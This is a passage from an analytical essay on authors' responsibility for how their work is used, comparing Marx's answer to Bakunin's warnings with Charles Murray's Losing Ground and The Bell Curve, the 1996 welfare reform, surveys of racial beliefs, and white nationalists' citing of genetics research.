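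Readers of Marx, like Fischhoff's informed groups, know how things turned out. They notice the word "dictatorship" because they know what Lenin did with it, and they may pass over "the battle of democracy". They also remember the prediction Bakunin got right. In the same book, Bakunin wrote that perhaps nowhere was social revolution as close as in Italy. He accused Marx of trying to imitate Bismarck's victories inside the workers' movement and of having declared war on social revolution. He also predicted that Marxist tactics would draw the workers into endless bargaining with governments and middle-class parties, which describes the German Social Democrats far better than the Bolsheviks. Bakunin had therefore predicted both that Marxists would be tyrants and that they would be too accommodating.

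Marx therefore had reasons to discount him. The warning came from a bitter rival who was often wrong and even more often unfair. Recent events also pointed the other way. In May 1871 the French army had killed thousands of Parisians while crushing the Commune, and Marx thought the Commune's leaders had given up their emergency powers too soon. To a socialist in 1874, the obvious danger was that a workers' government would be too weak to survive.

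Marx also had reasons at the time, apart from Bakunin's criticism, to take the warning seriously. In 1846 he invited Proudhon to join a correspondence network, and Proudhon wrote back urging him not to make them both leaders of a new intolerance. Marx had studied the French Revolution closely and knew that its Committee of Public Safety had sent fellow revolutionaries to the guillotine. In *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852), he even described a state that had escaped from the classes it was supposed to serve. Its huge bureaucracy and army had grown over French society like a parasite, and it seemed to have made itself completely independent. He therefore needed to explain why the same thing could not happen under a workers' government that also owned the factories.

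Calling Marx reckless would be unfair, because his notes suggest he honestly thought Bakunin's prediction was foolish. Negligence is a more plausible charge, and how serious it is depends on how we describe the harm. Bakunin warned of officials who would rule in the workers' name, refuse to give up power and treat the people as a herd. Marx could reasonably have expected that danger, and he did not answer the warning well. Nobody warned him about execution quotas or a famine that killed millions of peasants, and I don't think a sensible reader of *Statism and Anarchy* in 1874 would have expected either.

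Marx could still have addressed the danger he was warned of. When he sent his comments on the Gotha programme to the party's leaders in May 1875, a few months after finishing the notes, he said he was distancing himself from the programme partly because Bakunin was holding him responsible for everything the German party did. So he knew that people would blame him for what his followers did, and he cared. Yet in those comments he again called the transitional state a dictatorship and did not say how workers could remove the people running it. Engels published the comments in 1891, and Lenin built much of *The State and Revolution* on them.

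## What Murray argued and what he said he intended

Readers have to piece together Marx's intentions from pamphlets, drafts and private letters, while Murray has spent more than forty years explaining himself in books, essays and interviews. Much of his writing after 1994 responds to accusations, so his earlier statements, and anything he did not write for the public, deserve particular attention.

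### Losing Ground

Murray's first well-known book began with a puzzle, which he restated in a 1994 article excerpted in Contemporary Thinkers' *Welfare Reform*. In 1968, 13 per cent of Americans were poor by the government's definition. By 1980, spending on social welfare had quadrupled, but the poverty rate was again 13 per cent. Murray thought the true picture was worse, because the share of Americans who would have been poor without government aid had risen from about 18 per cent to 22 per cent over the same period.

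Murray argued that changes to government rules in the 1960s made it sensible for poor people to do things that would keep them poor. His example was an imaginary couple, Harold and Phyllis, who are expecting a baby. In 1960 Phyllis would lose her welfare payments if Harold lived with her, so they marry and he takes a dull job. By 1970 they can live together and keep the payments as long as they don't marry, so they stay single and he works when he feels like it. Murray insisted that the couple's characters were the same in both years.

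His remedy was to abolish federal support for people of working age, including cash welfare, food stamps, Medicaid and housing subsidies, leaving them to rely on jobs, relatives, friends and local services. He meant this seriously, although *Washington at Work*, a New York Times profile (DeParle, 1990), notes that he offered it as "a thought experiment". In 1993 he said on television that he wanted to "get rid of the whole welfare system, period". He was not always against giving poor people money, since *In Our Hands* (2006) proposed replacing the benefits with a yearly grant of $10,000 to every adult.

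The journalist Eric Alterman summarises the economic objections in Media Matters' *You've got to be taught to hate and fear*. The sociologist Christopher Jencks calculated that the share of Americans in poverty had halved between 1965 and 1980. The official definition Murray used leaves out food stamps and medical care, which had grown greatly. Murray also set his example of Harold and Phyllis in Pennsylvania, where welfare was unusually generous. Even there, by 1980, the couple would have had over 30 per cent more to live on if Harold had taken a minimum-wage job than if they had lived on Phyllis's welfare. These are serious problems for the book's evidence, but they do not show that Murray was insincere. He ended *Losing Ground* by predicting that reform would come when "generous people have stopped kidding themselves".

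### The Bell Curve

Ten years later, Herrnstein and Murray argued that colleges and employers had become so good at picking out clever people that they were creating a "cognitive elite", who studied together, married one another and lost touch with everyone else. They also argued that people with low test scores were sinking into an underclass. In eight chapters on poverty, crime, unemployment and similar problems, they used survey data on young white Americans to compare the effects of test scores with those of parents' income, education and occupation, and found that test scores usually mattered more. They estimated that environment accounts for about 40 per cent of the differences in intelligence between individuals, and genes for the rest.

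They then turned to race. Murray summarised this part in *"The Bell Curve" and its critics* (1995), an essay in Commentary. He wrote that people of every race score at every level, but that the average black American scores about 15 points below the average white American, at the sixteenth percentile of whites. He also wrote that the tests predict school and job performance about equally well for both groups. In the book, he and Herrnstein added that black, white and Latino workers with the same scores earned nearly the same wages.

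The passage on genes is shorter and more guarded than its reputation suggests. Herrnstein and Murray wrote that if they had convinced a reader that either genes or environment explained the whole gap, they had presented the other side badly. They thought it "highly likely" that both contributed and were "resolutely agnostic" about the size of each share. They asked readers to imagine learning tomorrow that the gap was entirely genetic, and said they could think of no legitimate reason to then treat any individual differently. In The New Republic that October, they wrote of the whole question, in italics, that "the answer doesn't much matter".

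Herrnstein and Murray say that genes probably play some part in why black Americans score lower, but they are agnostic about how large that part is. Someone who quotes them as saying that genes are the main reason is misquoting them.

Their policy chapters are much less guarded. They wanted to end most affirmative action, simplify the tax code, choose immigrants for their skills, and return many functions of government to neighbourhoods. They also thought women with low scores were having too large a share of the country's children, which they called "dysgenic pressure". They believed welfare made this worse because it made a baby "either free or even profitable" for poor women, and they urged the government to end the "extensive network of cash and services for low-income women who have babies". They said it should not subsidise births to rich women either, and should make contraception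 cheaper and easier to get. Anyone who cited *The Bell Curve* in favour of cutting benefits for poor mothers was representing its position accurately.

### The book proposal

Murray's stated aims are fairly consistent. In his 1995 essay he wrote that the findings on race had one real implication for government, which was to "return as quickly as possible to the cornerstone of the American ideal" of treating people as individuals. In a Forbes interview excerpted by Contemporary Thinkers, he said his political aspiration was "the restoration of the Jeffersonian republic". He also said he had been trying to dampen the public's fascination with genes and race.

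His proposal for *Losing Ground* gives a different impression. He wrote that the book would find buyers among the many decent white people who worried that they were secretly racist, because it "tells them they are not". He added that it would make them more comfortable with opinions they held but could not put into words. DeParle quoted the passage in The New York Times Magazine in October 1994, the month *The Bell Curve* came out. Alterman and the Southern Poverty Law Center both cite DeParle and say the passage is about *Losing Ground*, but a contributor to The New Republic that year described it as part of the proposal for *The Bell Curve*. The words would be far more damaging if he had written them about *The Bell Curve*, which has chapters on race and intelligence. *Losing Ground* is probably right, since the two sources that cite DeParle directly agree on it.

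Murray's essay answering his critics does not mention the passage. A charitable reader could take him to mean that many white people suspected welfare was doing harm, worried that thinking so was racist, and would be relieved to read an argument that welfare hurt poor people of every colour. A less charitable reader could say he was planning to sell prejudiced people a book that would clear their consciences. The passage fits both readings. It also comes from a book proposal, and authors tend to exaggerate when pitching to publishers.

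On either reading, Murray knew who would buy the book and what comfort they would take from it. This is not evidence that he wanted to encourage racism, but it is hard to reconcile with his later bafflement that anyone would see his work that way. Current Affairs reports that when old acquaintances called *The Bell Curve* bigoted, he said, "I'm befuddled by it". Alterman reports that in 1990 the Manhattan Institute, the think tank that had backed *Losing Ground*, asked Murray to take what he called "the genetic inferiority stuff" elsewhere. Murray also told a reporter that the subject had "all the allure of the forbidden", and that he and Herrnstein had hidden some of their reading on planes and trains.

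### Is he an extremist?

The Southern Poverty Law Center includes Murray in its files on extremists partly because of the sources he cited. The Center draws on an article by the journalist Charles Lane, who found that *The Bell Curve* cited seventeen contributors to Mankind Quarterly, a journal founded by believers in white genetic superiority. Lane also found that the book cited thirteen scholars with grants from the Pioneer Fund, which he said Nazi sympathisers and eugenicists had founded and run. Murray and Herrnstein relied especially on one of the journal's contributors, the psychologist Richard Lynn, whom they called a leading scholar of racial and ethnic differences.

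Murray answered that he had cited more than a thousand sources, and that most of the supposedly tainted ones were articles in respected refereed journals. He said that today's Pioneer Fund had about as much to do with its founder as the Ford Foundation has with Henry Ford, a notorious antisemite. When he later marked up the Center's entry as if he were its copy editor, he pointed out that all the original analysis in the eight chapters on social problems used data only on white people. National Review's *Charles Murray Finally Fights Back Against the SPLC* calls this devastating.

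It answers the charge against those eight chapters, but not the one against the pages on race, where the disputed researchers matter most. The comparison with Ford is also weak. The Center reports that the fund's president while Murray was writing was a personal friend of its founder and complained in 1994 that desegregation had wrecked the schools. In the essay defending his sources, Murray called J. Philippe Rushton, a Canadian psychologist who ranked three races on intelligence and many other traits, "a serious scholar who has assembled serious data". He added that he and Herrnstein had made a weaker case for genetic differences than the evidence allowed. Readers who had taken their agnosticism at face value might reasonably feel misled.

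The Center weakens its case by overstating it. It says Herrnstein and Murray believed that people are in the underclass solely because of their genes, which is incompatible with the 40 per cent they attributed to environment. It also calls the book's argument about births eugenic. Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, thinks Murray is a racist, but says that Murray does not argue for a programme of eugenics and that the mistake is easy to make. Murray wanted to stop paying for births, not to forbid them. Even so, he counted fewer births to mothers with low scores as a benefit of the policy, as the eugenicists would have.

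### Robinson on what Murray leaves out

Robinson disputes Herrnstein and Murray's claim that the genetic question has no moral weight. He charges that Murray's thesis exonerates white Americans, because slavery and segregation would seem to matter much less if the gap in test scores came from black Americans' genes. He thinks it was either blind or dishonest of Herrnstein and Murray to dismiss the question without mentioning this.

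He also thinks they never considered an obvious alternative. If black children had a slight genetic advantage and a racist society lowered their scores by more than that advantage, the figures would look the same. He says that ruling this out without investigating it requires assuming that racism has little effect, which is the point in dispute.

Murray had partly conceded the complaint about moral weight. In 1995 he wrote that even loyal friends thought he must be disingenuous when he said the genetic question was no big deal, and that he and Herrnstein had evidently "failed to make our case persuasively". But he still believed the case was right. He argued that what matters is that the gap exists and is hard to close, whatever its source.

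Murray and Robinson are partly answering different questions. Murray asks how to treat an individual, and he seems right about that, since nobody should treat a job applicant differently because of a group average. Robinson asks what a country owes a group it has wronged, and people's beliefs about why test scores differ plainly affect what they are willing to pay. Perhaps those beliefs should matter less than both men suppose. The United States would owe something for slavery and for the wealth it kept black families from building, whatever explained the difference in scores.

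Robinson's criticism of the last chapter of *The Bell Curve*, "A Place for Everyone", is weaker. He reads the chapter as an argument for keeping people in their proper places, and stresses that it praises Jefferson's idea of equality without mentioning that Jefferson thought black people inferior. That is a bad omission, but Herrnstein and Murray define a valued place as one where "other people would miss you if you were gone", which does not fit an argument for a caste system. They also warned that America was becoming a caste society, and thought this a disaster.

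His evidence from *Human Accomplishment* is better. Murray ranked artists and scientists by how much space they got in reference books, stopped counting at 1950 and said little of value had come since. Almost no black musicians apart from Duke Ellington made his list, though black Americans had invented blues and jazz by 1950. This method records the tastes of the people who wrote the reference books, but Murray presented the result as an objective measure of excellence.

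### Turkheimer, Harden and Nisbett on the science

Murray said on the writer Sam Harris's podcast that he had changed none of his views since 1994. Turkheimer, Harden and Nisbett, three psychologists who study intelligence, criticised him in *Charles Murray is once again peddling junk science about race and IQ* (2017). They accept more of his premises than his angrier critics do, agreeing that IQ tests measure something important, that genes explain part of the difference between individuals, and that average scores differ between racial groups. They object to his conclusion that the differences between groups are therefore probably partly genetic.

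If a farmer scatters handfuls of the same mixed seed on a rich field and a poor one, the height differences within each field will be largely genetic, but the difference between the fields will come entirely from the soil. Herrnstein and Murray made the same point in the book with seed corn planted in Iowa and the Mojave Desert, but they thought other evidence made a partly genetic explanation of group differences in IQ likely.

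Turkheimer and colleagues think the other evidence supports the opposite conclusion. Average American IQ scores rose by 18 points between 1948 and 2002, far too fast for genes to be the cause. Children adopted from poor families into better-off ones gain 12 to 18 points. The gap between black and white Americans has shrunk to about 10 points. They conclude that there is "currently no reason at all to think" that any significant part of this gap is genetic, though they admit that some well-informed scientists hold views closer to Murray's.

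Murray had dealt with some of this in his 1995 essay. He thought that most of the worldwide rise in scores probably reflected something other than a gain in real ability, but said the question was wide open. He also cited a preschool project whose pupils were nine points ahead at age three but had almost no lead at five. Neither point rebuts the adoption results. He also cited a statement signed by 52 scholars in the Wall Street Journal in December 1994, which he said endorsed all the book's main scientific findings. The signatories said there was no definitive answer to why the races differ in IQ.

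The disagreement is about what to assume while the evidence is incomplete. Murray called it "scientifically prudent" to suppose that genes and environment both contribute. Turkheimer and colleagues say that, given what governments have done with such ideas, the burden of proof is on the people who make the claim. This is another argument from inductive risk. It concerns how much evidence Murray needed, so someone can accept it without knowing whether he will turn out to be right.

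### What the racial comparison is for

Eric Siegel, who writes about data and prediction, argues in Scientific American's *The Real Problem with Charles Murray and "The Bell Curve"* that Herrnstein and Murray never explain why they compare the races at all. He says people who learn that race predicts test scores will use race like any other predictor when deciding whom to hire or trust, and he calls it reckless to leave readers to do this.

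Siegel goes too far when he says Herrnstein and Murray never try to steer readers away from prejudging people by race, since he himself discusses a section of their book that warns against it. The comparison does have a stated purpose, because they used it to argue against affirmative action in colleges and workplaces. Murray also wrote that it helps to explain why black and white workers earn different wages.

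But those purposes depend only on the gap in scores. The argument against affirmative action would be just as strong or weak if the gap were entirely environmental. By Herrnstein and Murray's own account, then, the passage on genes contributed nothing to their recommendations. Murray said they included it because the public was already fascinated by the question and educated people were in denial about it. That reason is understandable, but including the passage made the genetic question far more prominent than it had been.

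A public radio interviewer later asked Murray whether he might unwittingly have contributed to the alt-right, the loose movement of young white nationalists that grew up online in the 2010s. *How selective perception affects the campus free speech debate*, by Meyersburg, quotes him as answering that if he had, it was not because of anything he and Herrnstein wrote, but because of "what people want to say we wrote". He was taking the implication view, on which authors are not responsible for distortions of their work. This defense applies to racists who claim that *The Bell Curve* proves black people inferior, but not to those who quote the sentence on genes accurately.

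### The protest at Middlebury

In March 2017 a student club affiliated with the American Enterprise Institute brought Murray to Middlebury College in Vermont to speak about *Coming Apart*, his 2012 book on class divisions among white Americans. About 450 alumni signed *Open Letter to President Patton*, published in The Middlebury Campus, which called the visit a threat. In another letter to the paper, faculty members said that introducing him, "even to critique his arguments", would lend his ideas legitimacy. In *Reflections on the Revolution at Middlebury* (2017), Murray listed the protesters' names for him, including white supremacist, eugenicist and anti-gay, which he called "a new one".

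When Murray stood up to speak, most of the students turned their backs, read out a statement and chanted for about twenty minutes. Duke Law's *Charles Murray, Middlebury College* describes what followed. College officials moved him to another room to give the talk by video, with Allison Stanger, a political science professor, asking questions, and protesters set off fire alarms in the corridor. Afterwards, masked people blocked the way to the car. Someone grabbed Stanger's hair and twisted her neck, giving her a concussion. The college disciplined more than sixty students but suspended or expelled none. Turkheimer and colleagues, who called Murray's science junk two months later, also wrote that silencing people is wrong.

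### Rating the speech

Two Cornell psychologists, Wendy Williams and Stephen Ceci, wanted to know how people would judge the talk if they did not know who gave it. They transcribed the roughly 14 minutes that had gone out by video and sent the text, without naming the speaker, to 68 professors in the United States and Canada, asking them to rate it from 1 (strongly liberal) to 9 (strongly conservative). They sent it to another 68 professors, who were told it was by Murray, and paid 200 members of the public to rate it online. The results appear in *Who Decides What Is Acceptable Speech on Campus?* (2018).

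| Who rated the speech | Number of ratings | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors who did not know the speaker | 58 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Professors who knew it was Murray | 44 | 5.74 | 1.21 |
| Members of the public | 200 | 5.22 | 1.17 |

Professors who did not know the speaker's name put the talk almost exactly in the middle, and 37 of the 58 rated it between 4 and 6. The College Fix's *Professors judge scholar's work. They deem it centrist* quotes one who gave it a 4 because he or she associated the topic with liberals. Professors who were told the speaker was Murray rated it about half a standard deviation further right on average, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The true effect may be larger, because the professors who disliked Murray most may not have replied. Of those given his name, 65 per cent replied, compared with 84 per cent of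 the others.

So Murray's name affected how people read the words, and nothing in the talk seems to have alarmed anyone. Williams and Ceci also say that neither group of professors saw anything that deserved to be banned, but they had asked the professors only how liberal or conservative the text was. A speech's political leaning doesn't show whether it is true or harmful. They also chose the professors for convenience and tested no students, although students had done most of the protesting.

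Williams and Ceci's test provides very little evidence about Murray's books. In its notice for the lecture, *Coming Apart*, Middlebury College promised a talk about class, "placing particular emphasis on the White working class", but the protesters objected in their letters to his whole career. Williams and Ceci could have tested that objection by sending the professors his pages on genes and race, or on poor women's babies, with his name removed.

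## What followed from Murray's books

The protesters at Middlebury objected to Murray's whole career because of the harm they thought it had done. Critics mainly blame his books for cuts in aid to poor families, for spreading the belief that black Americans are less intelligent by nature, and for giving white nationalists a respectable authority to quote. Murray wanted the government to cut aid but says he did not want the other two outcomes. The evidence that his books contributed is also strongest for the cuts.

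### How *Losing Ground* reached Washington

In 1982 Murray was an unknown political scientist without a job. The Manhattan Institute, a four-year-old think tank that promoted free markets, gave him $30,000 to write about welfare. The novelist Tom Wolfe, in *Tom Wolfe on the Manhattan Institute's 25th Anniversary*, describes how its head, William Hammett, promoted books by inviting hundreds of journalists and intellectuals at a time to lunch at the Harvard Club, where the authors explained their work. The Institute for Public Accuracy, a critic of such think tanks, cites a study by Jean Stefancic and Richard Delgado that found the Manhattan Institute raised $125,000 to promote *Losing Ground* and pay Murray. Most of the money came from two conservative foundations. The institute also sent out 700 free copies of the book.

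Wolfe counts *Losing Ground* among the rare books that "redirect public policy all by themselves", which is hard to reconcile with all those lunches. Lawrence Mone, who succeeded Hammett, gives a more believable account in *How Think Tanks Achieve Public Policy Breakthroughs* (2002). He says others had already argued that antipoverty programmes hurt the poor, but nobody had put the data together in a way that would reach journalists, the audience Murray and the institute wanted. Murray did not invent the idea, just as Marx did not invent socialism. But he wrote for people who could change policy, and his sponsors made sure they heard about it.

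Murray returned to the subject in October 1993 with "The Coming White Underclass" in the Wall Street Journal. Unmarried women had 22 per cent of white babies in 1991, and he called births outside marriage the most important social problem of the time. In *Does Welfare Bring More Babies?*, Murray (1994) wrote that the centrepiece of his solution was to abolish all federal support for single women with children. The columnist Charles Krauthammer (1993), in *Subsidized Illegitimacy*, noted that Murray had turned a thought experiment in *Losing Ground* into a policy proposal. The Independent described the day the Wall Street Journal article appeared as the turning point in the welfare debate.

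Five weeks later, NBC News asked President Bill Clinton about Murray. "He did the country a great service," Clinton said, adding that he thought Murray's analysis was "essentially right". He agreed that ending payments would discourage some births outside marriage, but questioned whether doing so was morally right. These remarks appear in the Welfare Reform Working Group's *Talking Points* (1994), the administration's notes for responding to Murray, but Wolfe quotes only the praise.

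### Who ended welfare?

Clinton had promised to "end welfare as we know it" during the 1992 campaign, a year before Murray's article. He had cited a different scholar, David Ellwood, as an influence, and Ellwood went to Washington to help write the administration's plan. Ellwood explained in The American Prospect that the plan would have given people up to two years of support and training, then required them to work, in a subsidised job if they could not find another. It also relied on better child support and larger tax credits for low-paid parents. Ellwood rejected a central part of Murray's case, writing that no credible study traced more than a tiny part of the change in family structure to welfare benefits.

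Congress did not act on the plan, and in November 1994 the Republicans won both houses. Clinton vetoed two of their welfare bills and signed the third on 22 August 1996. Before that, Ellwood had described plans to cut people off after a time limit, without offering them a job, as "appalling". He thought Clinton's slogan, "two years and you're off", had encouraged such plans. Ellwood is a better example than Murray of a scholar whose idea others distorted, because legislators adopted his time limit without the guaranteed work that was supposed to follow it.

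Several people credit their own institutions with the law. Magnet, who edited the Manhattan Institute's magazine, gives Murray the credit in *Ending Welfare As We Knew It*. *Ending the Welfare State as We Know It* (Edwards 2026) stresses the work of Robert Rector at the Heritage Foundation, where Edwards was a fellow. The political scientist Andrew Rich (2004) is probably a better guide. In *The Policy Roles of Experts*, he writes that cash welfare had come under heavy attack, especially since *Losing Ground*, and that the law had features that answered Murray's criticisms. But he describes the law as a synthesis of work by many experts, advocates and ideologues.

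Some reform would probably have happened without Murray. Politicians had been arguing about welfare, work and marriage for decades, and Republican governors such as Tommy Thompson in Wisconsin had won votes with their own reforms before Clinton ran for president. Murray's most likely contribution was to persuade people that cutting aid could be kind to the poor. He also drew attention to births outside marriage. The law included a bonus for states that reduced them, and the Guttmacher Institute links this bonus to the view that welfare payments were the main cause of such births.

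The 1996 welfare reform law did much less than Murray had proposed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Personal Responsibility and Work Opportunity Reconciliation Act of 1996* (2026) summarises what Congress changed. *Lessons from the 1996 Welfare Reform Law Approaching Its 30th Anniversary* (2026), from Murray's think tank, the American Enterprise Institute, gives the number of people on each programme.

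| Programme | Murray's proposal for people of working age | The 1996 law | People receiving it in 1995 | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash welfare | Abolish | Replaced it with fixed grants to states, work requirements and a five-year limit on federal aid for most families | 13.7 million | 2.1 million |
| Food stamps | Abolish | Kept them, but cut benefits and set time limits for childless adults without work | 26.6 million | 42.4 million |
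| Medicaid (health insurance) | Abolish | Kept it | 36.3 million | 78.0 million (including a children's programme created in 1997) |

Cash welfare has nearly disappeared, as Murray wanted. But food stamps and Medicaid have grown greatly, and each now reaches many more people than cash welfare ever did.

### Work and deep poverty

The share of single mothers with jobs rose from 59 per cent in 1994 to 72 per cent in 2000 and has never fallen back to its old level, even in the recession that began in 2007. Scott Winship gives these figures in AEI's *Welfare Reform and Its Discontents* (2026), an edited version of his testimony to Congress. He works at Murray's think tank, but he opposed the welfare reform law in 1996 and says the results changed his mind.

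Economists have long disagreed about how much of this rise came from welfare reform and how much from a strong economy and the Earned Income Tax Credit, a supplement to low wages that Congress had expanded in 1993. Many studies attributed gains to the tax credit. They compared mothers of two or more children, whose maximum credit nearly doubled, with mothers of one child. If the economy and welfare reform affected both groups alike, any extra gain among mothers with larger families would have come from the credit.

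Looney (2026), in *Welfare Reform and the Earned Income Tax Credit in the 1990s*, argues that welfare reform affected mothers with two or more children differently from mothers with one child. He reports in Brookings' *Rethinking the 1990s “EITC success story”* that about 26 per cent of the first group were on welfare and not working before the reforms, against 13 per cent of the second. Employment rose by 17 percentage points in the first group and 7 in the second, and Looney says the difference in welfare use predicts those gains almost exactly. When he redid four influential studies to account for this difference, the estimated effect of the tax credit fell to zero.

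Henrik Kleven (2019), in *The EITC and the Extensive Margin*, had also found that the gains fitted welfare reform and the economy better than the tax credit. Winship cites two older studies that put the effect of reform at only about three percentage points. If Looney is right, the reform that Murray encouraged had a much larger effect on work than economists used to think. That doesn't mean the mothers were better off, because Looney thinks many took jobs only after cash aid became harder to get, and that this probably caused more hardship than the usual account suggests. In other research, reported in the Upjohn Institute's *Under welfare reform, single moms gained work experience, but not higher wages*, Looney and Dayanand Manoli found that the extra experience did little to raise wages.

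The hardest dispute is about deep poverty, meaning an income below half the official poverty line (about $16,000 for a couple with two children in 2024). Trisi (2026), in *Thirty Years of Evidence Show TANF Policies Reduced Access to Cash Assistance*, says deep poverty among children in single-mother families rose from 5.4 per cent in 1995 to 7.4 per cent in 2005. He writes for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which favours more generous aid. Winship replies with a study by Kevin Corinth, Bruce Meyer and Derek Wu that found deep poverty among single-parent families fell from 4.4 per cent in 1995 to 3.8 per cent or less in 2016.

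Part of the disagreement is about data. People often leave benefits out when they answer surveys, which makes them look poorer than they are. Corinth and his colleagues used administrative records, while Trisi corrected survey figures for missing benefits. But the estimates also cover different people and different years, so both could be right. Trisi stops in 2005 because other programmes expanded later and blunted the law's effects. If he is right, the lower figure for 2016 partly reflects the growth of food stamps, a programme Murray wanted to abolish.

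Trials in the 1990s are better evidence of what work requirements caused. In 11 pilot programmes, researchers randomly chose which families had to meet a work requirement to get cash aid. Trisi reports that, on average, the requirements lowered the poverty rate by 2.1 percentage points and raised the deep poverty rate by 2.9. They increased employment in the first two years in eight programmes, but in five of those eight, employment among families without a requirement had caught up or moved ahead by the fifth year.

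The researchers counted only earnings and government aid, so they would have missed help from relatives. They also did not test the whole 1996 law. But random assignment makes it unlikely that the economy or the tax credit explains the results, which suggest that requiring work helped some families over the poverty line and left others with almost nothing.

Murray also expected less welfare to mean fewer births outside marriage. Magnet admits that this prediction failed, since almost 70 per cent of black children still had unmarried mothers. Winship thinks it largely succeeded, because the birth rate among unmarried women stopped rising after fifty years of increases and is now lower than at any time since 1987. They use different measures, and the share of babies with unmarried mothers can stay high while unmarried women have fewer babies, if married women also have fewer children or if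 marriage becomes less common. Winship calls the evidence on marriage and births more circumstantial than the evidence on work.

### Responsibility for a use he wanted

Murray wanted the government to stop paying cash welfare, and the law moved a long way in that direction, so he can't say that Congress misread him on this point. On the implication view, the law is a faithful use of his ideas, and he is answerable for it. On the view that blame rests with the person who acts, the members of Congress and the president are responsible. Their responsibility need not reduce Murray's, though, because Nozick argued that responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided among people.

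On the foreseeability view, Murray's responsibility depends on his reasons. Anyone could foresee that some families would lose their income and not find work. Murray thought jobs, relatives and local services would replace most of it, and that people would be better off outside a system that rewarded bad choices. If he had good evidence for that, he took a justified risk. If Jencks was right that Murray's figures left out most of what the programmes had achieved, the evidence was much weaker than Murray made it look, and that would be a better reason to criticise him than the law's later results. His share of any blame is probably modest, because so many other people wanted reform and Congress kept the largest programmes he opposed.

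### Beliefs about inborn ability

Interviewers for the General Social Survey, which has run since 1972, tell people that black Americans have worse jobs, income and housing than white Americans and ask whether various explanations are true. One is that most black people "have less in-born ability to learn". About a quarter of white respondents agreed in 1977, and roughly one in seven did by the early 1990s. About one in ten agreed in 1996, two years after *The Bell Curve* came out, and fewer than one in ten did in 2018.

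The belief that black people are less intelligent than white people had been declining among white Americans long before *The Bell Curve*, and if the book made them more likely to hold it, it did not reverse the trend. Just the Social Facts (2023), a blog about survey data, combines older polls that asked white people whether black people were as intelligent as they were. The share who said yes rose strongly over the decades before 1991, apart from a dip in the mid-1960s. Morgan (2022) found in *Prejudice, Bigotry, and Support for Compensatory Interventions to Address Black–White Inequalities* that prejudice among white adults fell slightly after 2006 and up to 2020, beyond what the replacement of older generations by younger ones would explain.

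The trend still doesn't clear Murray, because the belief might have declined faster without him. We can't compare the United States with a similar country where the book never appeared, and there is no obvious way to construct one, as Magness and Makovi did when they built an imitation Marx out of other authors. People may also have become less willing to admit the belief to an interviewer, and a small group of readers could have become much more convinced without changing the national average.

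The question also fits poorly with what Herrnstein and Murray wrote. It is about "most" black people, while they wrote about averages and about genes as one probable cause among others, so a reader who accepted everything in *The Bell Curve* could honestly answer no.

Two other findings make the survey harder to interpret. *The decline of reasons* (2017), on the blog Just the Social Facts, shows that agreement has risen among black respondents and has been higher among them than among white respondents since 2000. Agreement was also only loosely connected with conservative views on policy, less closely than the belief that black people lack willpower was. The blog suggests this is because some people may think nobody should be held responsible for conditions that are not their fault.

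That is some evidence against Robinson's worry that a genetic explanation would make white Americans less willing to help. AP-NORC's *Changing Attitudes About Racial Inequality* (2019) adds some more. It found that 52 per cent of Americans in the 2018 survey thought the government spent too little on improving conditions for black people, more than ever before. But these opinions have many causes too, and Robinson could say that support would have grown more without Murray.

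### White nationalists and IQ research

Racists could cite a genetic explanation for differences in test scores before Murray wrote about it. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen called it a "not unreasonable hypothesis" that genes were strongly implicated in the test-score gap between black and white Americans. Joseph (2026), a critic of hereditarianism, describes Jensen's work in *The IQ Hereditarian Ship Is Sinking* as a major inspiration for people who hold that view today.

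*The Bell Curve* made the argument far more visible. A hostile account from the time, published by Rethinking Schools and also titled *The Bell Curve*, lists an 11-page extract in The New Republic, a full opinion page of extracts in the Wall Street Journal and a Newsweek cover story. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the publisher had sent early copies to likely supporters and kept them from likely critics. This probably helped the book seem respectable before scholars had time to answer it. White nationalists could then point to a bestseller by a Harvard psychologist and a well-known policy writer instead of an obscure journal.

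It is harder to find out whether this recruited anyone. The sociologist Aaron Panofsky and colleagues have studied how white nationalists use genetics. They began with the forum Stormfront, where 153 members had posted their ancestry test results. When the results suggested ancestry they did not want, other members often reassured them or found reasons to doubt the tests. People who can explain away their own DNA tests are unlikely to have taken their beliefs from a passage in Herrnstein and Murray, or to give them up because the passage is cautious.

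In *How White Nationalists Mobilize Genetics* (2021), Panofsky, Dasgupta and Iturriaga also looked at people who collect academic research on group differences under the name "human biodiversity". They argue that white nationalists read genetics papers, discuss methods and build what the paper calls a counterscience, and so are not simply ignorant of the field. These white nationalists hope to change what the public takes for granted before they try to win power. Some people who share these aims have misused children's genetic data. For people like this, *The Bell Curve* is one source among many, and recent genetics papers are often more useful because they look newer and more technical.

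The man who murdered ten black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022 cited genetics papers in a 180-page document he posted online. One was a 2018 study of the genetics of educational attainment in about 1.1 million people. He distorted the research, since everyone in the study had European ancestry and it could not show why black and white Americans score differently. The scientists who wrote about the document afterwards were concerned with his use of genetics papers, not with Murray. He may have mentioned Murray elsewhere in the document, but their accounts give no basis for linking the murders to Murray's books.

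Even a citation would prove little by itself. The attacker also copied much of his document from the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. A killer might cite Murray to give academic support to a plan he already had. To show that the book influenced him, we would need evidence of when he read it and what he believed before.

### A writer who goes further

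Some academic writers openly make claims that Herrnstein and Murray would not make. One is Nathan Cofnas, a philosopher whom The Japan Times (2024) describes as working where science and philosophy meet. In "A Guide for the Hereditarian Revolution", posted in February 2024, he criticises hereditarian scholars for being too timid. He argues that "wokism" follows logically from the belief that all racial groups have the same inborn abilities, and that conservatives can defeat it only by persuading educated people that the belief is false. He also predicts that, under a strict meritocracy, the share of Harvard professors who are black would approach zero.

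Turkheimer, one of the psychologists who criticised Murray in 2017, replied to Cofnas in August 2026 in a post called "The Cofnas Manifesto". Joseph published his own criticism that month, relying partly on the point about seeds in different soils, which Herrnstein and Murray also accepted.

Herrnstein and Murray wrote that the cause of the gap hardly mattered, while Cofnas thinks a whole political programme depends on it. *Facing Reality*, Murray's 2021 book on race, also says little about causes, which is the kind of caution Cofnas objects to. *The Bell Curve* does not imply Cofnas's programme, because a reader would also have to answer confidently a question that Herrnstein and Murray left open, and reject their view that it is unimportant.

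But Murray made the first of those steps easier when he said in 1995 that the book had understated the case for genetic differences.

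## What precautions authors owe, and whether they work

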